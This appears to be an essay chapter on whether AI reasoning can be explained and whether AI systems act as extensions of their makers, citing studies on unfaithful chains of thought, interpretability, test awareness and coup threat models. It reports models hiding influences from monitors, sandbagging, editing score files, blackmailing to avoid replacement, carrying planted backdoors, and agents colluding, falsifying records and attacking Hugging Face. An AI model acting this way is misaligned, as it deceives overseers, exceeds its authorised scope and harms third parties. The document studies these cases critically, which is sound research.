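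Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested such explanations by planting the real reason. They gave three open models 50 requests, such as to list the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Einstein appeared in more than 99 per cent of the lists. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave either an extreme reason to leave him out (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientists have exploited his name). Most of the new lists omitted him, and the researchers asked the models why.

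The three models disclosed the extreme reason in 1, 5 and 18 per cent of their replies. In the rest, they usually gave an invented explanation, such as a wish to cover more fields of science. They disclosed the plausible reason more often, in 14, 35 and 71 per cent of replies.

Asking a model about a planted thought is an unusual test, and stronger models may do better. But the researchers could recognise the invented explanations only because they already knew the true one. A bank customer who asks a model why it refused her loan does not know the true reason, and a true answer and an invented one would both sound sensible to her.

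### Reading the chain of thought

The planted sentences changed the models' answers, so a chain of thought can affect the answer a model gives. A reader can learn something from it, but it may leave out the factor that most influenced the answer.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, acknowledge what influenced their answers. Its researchers asked multiple-choice questions once normally and once with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer C. If the model switched to C, the hint had almost certainly caused the change. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring let them earn points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every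 time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of their chains of thought.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, ran a larger version on 12 open models. He used 498 questions and six kinds of misleading hint, and found 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer the hint pointed to. He then searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

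| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and final answer | 32.4 per cent |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4 per cent |
| Final answer only | 0.5 per cent |
| Neither | 11.8 per cent |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in two-thirds of cases. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B usually mentioned it. Models were fairly open about following a professor, but their final answers usually left out the hint when it was a leaked or stolen answer.

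In Young's figures, 88 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 25 per cent in Anthropic's, but the two measured different things. Young counted words that referred to the hint, while Anthropic counted acknowledgements that the hint had been used. A chain of thought that dismissed the professor's opinion and then arrived at the same answer would count as a mention for Young. He reports elsewhere that the choice of classifier alone can change such results by up to 30 percentage points. Both studies found that the chain of thought reveals much that the answer omits, and that some influences appear in neither the chain of thought nor the answer.

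Newer models may reveal less about their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced on 3 September that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an overseer is less able to detect particular behaviour from what the model writes. The model's technical report, quoted in The Stack, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial". OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

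OpenAI added that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that was harder to see. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

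According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". One threat to it is a change in how companies build models. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design, in which the model runs its internal numbers through the same layers of computation repeatedly before it produces a word, so more of the work can happen without any text. The safety experts cited by Fortune worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and extending it until people could read none of the reasoning. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

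### Examining the computation inside

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity, without relying on what it writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most promising methods so far. The researchers work at Anthropic and mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

At each point in a text, the model holds a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The final list determines the next word. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to read the lists in between. For each layer they measured how a small change in the list would alter the final list, both at that point in the text and at later points, and averaged the result over a thousand samples of text. If *h* is the list at a middle layer and *h*-final is the last one, the calculation is:

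*J* = average of ∂*h*-final / ∂*h*

scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

Here *W* is the model's table for converting its final list into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The full method also rescales the numbers before applying *W*. The highest-scoring words are those that the internal activity makes the model more likely to produce at some point, even if it never produces them. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for *J*.

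For example, researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answered "8" without writing "spider", but "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the computation. That alone would not show that the model used the concept, so the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left everything else alone. The answer changed to "6". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes another test, in which replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

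This is better evidence than a model's own account, because the researchers can change the supposed reason and see whether the decision changes too. They have also used the lens to check for misbehaviour. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a tester asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false values, the lens showed the word "manipulation". In a model that Anthropic had trained to sabotage code, the words "fraud" and "secretly" appeared even when the request was ordinary and the output looked normal.

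The lens covers only a small part of the computation. The patterns it detects account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal numbers. They strongly affect what the model can report, but much of its processing bypasses them. In one test, researchers replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. Asked to name an author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit could similarly become automatic and never appear in the lens, and they do not claim that monitoring the lens is sufficient.

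The output is also a list of single words with no grammar. If the words "applicant", "debt" and "refuse" appeared during a loan decision, a reader would not know whether the debt caused the refusal or belonged to someone else.

Anthropic was studying its own models, but it published the method and invited outside comment. Neel Nanda leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, a competitor. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, he reports that he replicated the core claims on an open model. He expects the lens to help suggest what auditors should investigate, but also to produce many false alarms and miss important things. He adds that basically no existing technique can reliably flag everything important.

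### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Even if nobody can fully establish a model's reasons, testers can still put it in many situations and see what it does. This works only if the model behaves the same way outside tests.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from the people they work for. The training taught two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against such behaviour. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the trained models also wrote more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that recognising a test made them less likely to act covertly. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

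Gurnee and colleagues tested this more directly with an invented scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. In 180 runs the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71 per cent of them it stated that the scenario was a test. The researchers then suppressed the model's internal patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". With these suppressed, the model identified the test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

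Suppressing so many patterns may have disturbed the model in other ways. The model still declined in 93 per cent of runs, often saying that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test was not its only reason for behaving well. But the result shows that a good record can mislead. After 180 runs without blackmail, the 3/*n* rule from the bail example would put the true rate below about 1.7 per cent, yet the observed rate was about 7 per cent with the patterns suppressed. The rule assumes that the tests are like the situations people care about, which may not hold if the model can tell them apart.

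### Are people any easier to understand?

People are also bad at explaining their own decisions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

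In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they often gave reasons for a choice they had never made. In a later study, the team secretly altered Swedish voters' answers to a political questionnaire. The voters noticed no more than 22 per cent of the changes, and many defended policies they had opposed a few minutes earlier. These results are very close to what Hao and colleagues found in models. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache similarly compare choice blindness, as this effect is known, to a model's false account of its own addition.

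John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand full transparency from machines are applying a double standard. People accept a judge's explanation in terms of her beliefs and aims, without asking to scan her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think people should expect the same kind of explanation from a machine, without requiring more detail.

The charge holds against anyone who rejects machines only because nobody can trace every step. But people trust a judge partly for reasons that do not depend on her explanations. They share a psychology with her, so they can guess how anger or ambition might affect her even when she denies it. Models learn from human writing and can imitate human explanations, but the addition example shows that the process that produces their answers may be quite different from a person's.

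Judges also differ from one another. A judge who dislikes young men will treat some defendants unfairly, but other judges can notice that her sentences are unusual, and a defendant can appeal to a court that does not share her prejudice. If every court used the same model, its prejudice would look normal, and the appeal would go to another copy of the model.

A senior judge has a public record of decisions going back decades. Companies replace their models every few months, and nobody can be sure that the old model's record applies to the new one. The threat of prison also deters some judges from taking bribes, whatever their private motives. Nobody knows whether a threat would have a similar effect on a model.

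Models are easier to examine than people in some ways. Researchers can give a model the same loan application a thousand times and change only the applicant's name, whereas a bank manager would remember the first application. The hint experiments depend on this kind of repetition, and the lens experiments depend on access to internal activity that psychologists don't have when they study people. These advantages are large for routine decisions, where a test can look exactly like ordinary work, but smaller for a simulated nuclear crisis, which a model could reasonably treat as fiction.

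It is therefore fair to ask more of a machine when it lacks the other protections people rely on with human officials. The extra requirement could be a second, independently built system, a long trial or a right of appeal to a person. Any of these may do more good than an explanation that nobody can verify.

### Rudin and London

In a 2019 article on high-stakes decisions, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use models they can read. She objects to the common practice of building an opaque model and then a simpler one to explain it. If the simpler model matched the opaque one in every case, nobody would need the opaque one. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some cases, and the person relying on it may not know which.

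Rudin also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and criminal record. Her best-known example is a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
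3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. In all other cases, predict no arrest.

This list was about as accurate on records from Florida as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose maker keeps the formula secret. A defendant can check the list for mistakes about his own record. He can also object to its use of age and sex, which he could not do if he did not know they counted.

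Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, responded that same year to the demand for explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium steadies people's moods. They use both because patients who take them do better. London argues that medicine should likewise judge AI systems by careful evidence of their accuracy on a defined task. A convincing explanation can be worse than none. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which seemed an obvious way to prevent sudden death. A trial then showed that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

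A study of pneumonia patients supports part of each view. Researchers in the 1990s trained models on hospital records to predict which patients would die, so that the others could go home. Asthmatics died less often in those records because the hospital had sent them straight to intensive care, so the models learned that asthma lowered the risk. Using such a model to send asthmatics home would have endangered them, even though it scored well on past data. Doctors spotted the error because one of the models consisted of rules they could read. London could reply that accuracy on old records was the wrong test and that a trial of the actual decisions would have exposed the problem. However, such a trial would have exposed it only after some patients had come to harm.

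When a readable model does about as well as an opaque one, Rudin's advice is clearly better, because people can find some errors before they harm anyone. London's standard is more useful when the opaque model is much more accurate and the same decision comes up often enough for a trial, as in breast cancer screening. Neither standard helps much with a language model that advises on a war, because nobody can write a short list of rules that does the same work or run the trial.

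### When to defer to a system that nobody can follow

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when it is rational to believe a system without understanding its reasoning. One view, which follows Raz's advice about the pharmacist, is that a more reliable system's answer should replace your own reasons. Lange thinks this is too risky with opaque systems. A human expert facing a question beyond her knowledge may hesitate or contradict herself, and her colleagues can usually reconstruct how she reached her view. A doctor who replaces her own judgement with an unexplained diagnosis has no reasons left to help her notice if it is wrong.

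Lange would have people treat the system's answer as strong evidence alongside their own. They should defer to it by default when it has a well-established advantage, but hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which testers have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

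He argues that this also keeps people's skills alive and gives them a reason to supervise machines that does not depend on moral principle.

The last exception is Meehl's broken leg again, and it is dangerous because most of the bail judges who thought they had found one were wrong. Lange's approach therefore needs evidence about the people as well as the system. A hospital could record each time a doctor overrode the software, along with her reason and the outcome, and learn which reasons justify an exception. Checking whether systems disagree also requires care. If two models learned from much the same text, their agreement adds little confidence, because they may share a mistake.

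The first exception matters most for handing major decisions to AI. No one has validated an AI system on whether to go to war, so under Lange's rule a government has no default reason to defer to one on that question. The government can still check the system's arguments and use them, as it would anyone else's.

### Harari on the loss of understanding

The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears people will eventually be unable to check the arguments. In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) he warned that AI might soon make finance too complicated for any human to understand, and asked what would happen to politics if a government had to wait for an algorithm to approve its budget. In *Nexus* (2024) he recalled that few politicians or regulators had understood the complex mortgage investments that contributed to the 2008 crash, and suggested that AI could invent far more complicated ones. He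 thinks people could lose their understanding of politics and science in a similar way.

Most people already depend on experts to judge things they can't judge themselves. No single person understands every part of an airliner, but somebody understands each part, and others with the same training can look for mistakes. A voter who cannot judge a central bank's forecast can see whether independent economists accept it. If an AI system made the forecast and no economist could follow it either, the voter would learn nothing new from their acceptance, because they would only be trusting the system as she does.

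The loss would be less serious in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof, than in finance, where no program can establish that a new kind of investment is safe. AI systems could also improve human understanding by explaining difficult subjects to more people, although those explanations might be invented, as the account of carrying the one was.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a way to detect a loss of understanding. They worry that AI can now produce safety documents that look coherent even if nobody who relies on them understands the system. Under their proposal, anyone deciding whether to deploy an AI system would have to show that they can explain the case for its safety, reason from it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise it. They would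 also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The researchers have designed such tests for two scenarios but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

A finance minister today might fail such a test on her own budget, but she could find an adviser who would pass. If nobody could pass, voters could still remove her, but her successor would have no better grounds for changing the budget than she had for signing it.

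## Whether AI systems are extensions of their makers or can become independent

A minister who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning might still trust it if she knew whose aims it served. The simplest answer is that it serves its maker's aims, because a machine does only what somebody built it to do. People were arguing about this answer before anyone had built a computer.

### From Lovelace to Samuel

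In 1840 the English mathematician Charles Babbage lectured in Turin on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he designed but never completed. The Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of the lectures in French. Ada Lovelace translated it into English in 1843 and added long notes, written in close collaboration with Babbage according to the editor of Menabrea and Lovelace. She thought the engine might work on "other things besides numbers", a phrase quoted in Australian National University's *Ada Lovelace*, but she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. In the note reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

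Lovelace was right that the Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. That is still true of a tax calculator, whose programmer wrote every rule, but not of a trained model. Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann Hypothesis until November 2026, so nobody could have ordered Claude to perform the steps.

The mathematician Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed that the evidence she had gave her no reason to expect more of machines, but he rejected the stronger claim that a machine can never surprise anyone. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote. In his view, people miss this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-digit number and returned another, and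 he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

Turing was right that people can write a machine's rules without knowing what the rules will lead to. But a machine can surprise its maker without being independent, since Turing's program did exactly what he had told it to do. His proposal to teach a "child machine" with rewards and punishments came closer to independence, because the teacher would no longer write the rules. The later stages of AI training today resemble this method.

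Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, thought that learning machines had already begun to escape their makers' control. His main example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) was a draughts program that, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the man who had programmed it. He feared that people would understand such machines too slowly to correct them, and wrote that criticism of what a machine did "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

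Wiener also feared that a machine would pursue the goal people had stated instead of the one they meant. If a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, it may bankrupt its owner with bottles nobody wants before he learns that he should have stopped production. Wiener concluded that people should make sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He applied this to nuclear war, which a machine could learn to fight only through war games. If the rules for winning those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of national survival. Something close to this happened in Payne's simulated crises, where some models won by using nuclear weapons.

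Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the draughts program and published a refutation four months later. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them. He never changed his mind, and in comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

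Samuel was right that nothing magical happens inside a learning machine, and his phrase "subsidiary intentions" describes the danger well. Suppose a programmer tells a machine to win, and the machine calculates that it would win more often if nobody could switch it off. This goal of staying on follows from the programmer's goal, yet the programmer would have forbidden it if asked. Wiener's warnings did not require the machine to have a will. Samuel noted in his comments that Wiener had attributed the danger of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in 1952.

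### Independence of origin, aim and control

Wiener and Samuel could both be right because "independent" has several meanings. A system is independent in origin if its makers did not cause its behaviour. It is independent in aim if it pursues something other than what they want, and independent in control if they cannot predict what it will do or stop it in time.

No AI system today is independent in origin, since people chose its training text, wrote the program that grades it and paid for the electricity. But a system can still be independent in the other two senses. Suppose an airline trains an AI agent to answer complaints and rewards it for satisfied customers. The agent learns to promise refunds that the airline's rules forbid. The airline caused this behavior through its scoring but did not want it. If the agent answers 10,000 customers on its first night, it will have made these promises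 before any manager arrives at work.

Samuel's argument is about where a system comes from, which helps to decide whom to blame. But someone deciding whether to give a system authority needs to know what it aims to do and whether its makers control it. A system extends its makers' power if it pursues their aims and stays under their control, but if it does neither, it takes power away from everyone, including them. There is good evidence that both happen.

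### Models that take after their makers

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models from companies in the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, without saying they were interested in its opinions. In a new conversation, they showed the model its description and asked how favourably the writer seemed to regard the person. They repeated this in each of the six official United Nations languages that the model supported.

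American models answering in English assessed Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models assessed Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, in line with their makers' reputations. Teuken, a German model that its developers had designed to reflect European values, gave assessments that differed from the other models' when it answered in French and Spanish.

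The title slightly overstates what the experiment can show. The same model also gave different assessments in different languages, and these differences resembled those between regions, so some of the pattern may come from what people write in Chinese or English rather than from a company's decisions. The models are also two years old. But the source of the tendency hardly matters to a country that hands decisions to a foreign model, because the model has it either way.

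Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. The chatbot sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving an opinion, which surprised some experts, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). The software developer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt. In *Grok* (Willison, 2025), he describes asking for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject before replying.

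Apparently nobody had told Grok 4 to search for Musk's views. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk might have said. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company treated this as a fault and changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A model can therefore defer to its owner without being told to, though this explanation comes from xAI, which had an obvious interest in denying that Musk was behind the searches.

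Two months earlier, Grok had begun to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. One person with access had altered the model's answers to all users for several hours, and xAI's normal review had not prevented it. xAI's competitors also use system prompts, so they could change their own models just as quickly.

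### AI-enabled coups

Steering a chatbot can influence opinion, but someone who can steer the systems that run an army or a civil service might be able to take over a country. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, whose comparison of human and AI takeovers was discussed earlier, published *AI-Enabled Coups* with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to fire on crowds and officials to carry out orders, and that sometimes enough of these people refuse for the attempt to fail. If AI systems could do this work, a small group would no longer need their cooperation.

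Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to serve him while behaving normally in tests, and those models could pass the loyalty on when they helped build their successors. If armed forces then bought systems based on the models, he could control weapons that generals believed were under their command. A few people could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup or hack an opponent's defences.

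Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument depends on how capable future systems become and how widely governments use them. But researchers have tested whether a hidden loyalty could survive safety training. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The researchers planted it deliberately, as a company's head planning a coup would. The models they used are now old, and detection methods have improved since.

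Giving power to an AI system that its owner controls gives power to the owner. If a parliament lets a model divide a health budget, and the company that runs the model can change its instructions overnight, then whoever can change the instructions controls the budget, though the parliament may think it has replaced political bargaining with impartial calculation. That person or body might be the chief executive, a foreign government that can legally compel the company, or a single employee, as apparently happened at xAI.

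Better alignment does not solve this problem and can make it worse, because a perfectly obedient system would follow even its owner's unlawful orders. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to make models refuse to help with coups, including those by the developers' own leaders, and to let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties. Anthropic has adopted part of this. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

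This protection works by giving the system aims somewhat independent of its owner's. A model that can refuse an unlawful order from its maker might also refuse a lawful one because it has misjudged the situation. People have reason to want this kind of refusal if they mainly fear dictators, and obedience if they mainly fear the AI systems themselves. A developer can reduce this conflict by training a model to refuse openly but never to resist being corrected or switched off, though the developer then has to establish that the training worked.

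### Experiments on disobedience

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies as email assistants in fictional firms. In their best-known scenario, a version of the one described earlier, the assistant could blackmail an executive over his affair to stop him from replacing it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

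The assistant's instructions gave it a business goal and did not ask for blackmail. The researchers varied the scenario to find out what caused the behaviour. Either the threat of replacement or a conflict between the assistant's goal and the firm's new plans was enough to lead some models to blackmail. Instructions not to endanger people or use private information as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not stop it.

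The researchers had deliberately closed off milder options, and they wrote that they had not seen such behaviour in real use. Given a story with one convenient secret and one deadline, a model may also continue it as a thriller would. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. If it had only been playing along with a fiction, it should have blackmailed him more often when it said it was in a test. The experiments showed in 2025 that models could act against their makers' wishes in a contrived setting, and a year later some did so outside one.

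### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents hacking exercises from a set called ExploitGym. The instructions made it clear that each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, the flag, from a target program by using only one particular flaw. Because of mistakes in the exercises, an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets could not be exploited this way, and the agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

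OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained access to its servers. Two of the investigators work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

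Within hours of the first messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise, so they did not need to steal the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, and they looked for a way to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

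The agents also organised themselves. One assigned work to hundreds of others, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises, to learn something useful to the rest. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. These were small trials, and where the agents gave a reason for the falsification, it was to deceive the scorer rather than people.

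Nobody had ordered the agents to communicate, to attack another company or to falsify records. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. When it began, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for some hours, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in anyway. At least one agent refused. The version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong quotes that agent's reasoning, in which it called the activity malicious.

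The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. By its own account, OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. This is the delay Wiener described. OpenAI had the authority to stop the agents throughout, but did not know that it needed to.

The investigation has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose records it read, and that they cannot rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, but Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging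 Face* that the company has still not disclosed everything. The numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable, but the evidence for the motive comes largely from the agents' chains of thought, which can leave out what influenced them.

### Anthropic's disclosures and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and the earliest cases dated from April. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said it had set up the tests wrongly.

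These cases are strong evidence about developers' control over their models, because real organisations suffered break-ins that Anthropic did not intend and had not disclosed for months. They are weaker evidence about the models' aims, because a model told to hack in a test may still be following its instructions when it attacks the wrong target through a connection its testers left open. At OpenAI, by contrast, the agents did things their instructions ruled out.

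In September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. It would, for example, change files that nobody had asked it to touch. OpenAI found that the model was partly independent in aim while the company still had control of it. By mid-November OpenAI had a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, but public reports do not establish how much of the fault it had corrected by then.

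### Faults of training or signs of a will?

Samuel could have accepted all these events and still denied that the machines had wills of their own. He could have argued that cheating was the natural result of OpenAI training its agents to get high scores and then giving many of them tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI also left the agents a way to reach one another, and one researcher told Wijk and colleagues that they had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases.

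A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) also suggests that the system was simply "trying very hard to complete the task". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, takes a much graver view in the essay, which she wrote in a personal capacity. Six months earlier, the typical publicly documented case was a single agent altering a test so that it would pass. She thinks the July attack was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. She thinks another jump of the same size in the agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead them to try very hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She also expects that frontier agents will probably be able to set one up within six months.

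Nobody has a way to measure a partial takeover, and the agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer in the period that Cotra and her colleagues studied. But the simpler explanation does not account for everything. Bad instructions cannot be the whole cause, because the instructions stated which method to use and the agents understood them. A drive to complete its own task does not explain why an agent would help others to its own disadvantage. Some of the agents that volunteered had little to lose because they already expected the scorer to disqualify them, but an agent interested only in its own score would then have had no reason to do anything. Wijk and colleagues attribute the help partly to a general inclination to assist other agents.

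Training could have produced that inclination too. It is the best available explanation, and it does not require the agents to have a will. But it does not show that they were extensions of OpenAI. If training gives a system an aim that its makers did not want, the system is independent in aim, whatever the cause. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been the same whether or not the agents had wills.

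Whether training is to blame matters more for the future, because engineers can correct a fault in training once they find it, by repairing the exercises and no longer rewarding agents that cheat. That is a good reason to expect fewer attacks of exactly this kind. It gives less assurance against other surprises, because OpenAI did not know what its training had taught these agents until they acted on it. The earlier attempt to train covert behaviour out of two OpenAI models also made them more likely to recognise tests, so even a successful correction can be hard to confirm.

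### Tools or agents?

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who studies AI ethics, argues that robots are tools. *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), whose deliberately provocative title she later regretted, holds people entirely responsible for robots because people design, own and operate them and determine their goals, directly or indirectly. She thinks that treating a machine as a being in its own right distracts attention from its owner. Wiener, who had made the same comparison earlier, wrote that an owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

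The most developed recent version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades while people adapted. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and argue that people can limit its power even as it becomes more capable. A model that can write harmful emails, for example, cannot send them without access to an email account. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely less on giving models good aims and more on ordinary safeguards, such as narrow permissions, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. They expect much human work to consist of supervising AI.

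Yuval Noah Harari takes the opposite view in *Nexus*. He argues that a printing press cannot choose which books to print and an atom bomb cannot choose a target, but an AI system can make decisions and produce new ideas, so it is an agent and not a tool. His example is Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, where Facebook's algorithms recommended posts that incited hatred of the Rohingya minority. Facebook's managers had programmed the algorithms to keep people using the site, and the algorithms learned to do this by promoting outrage. Harari concludes that the algorithms bear some of the responsibility for the violence that followed.

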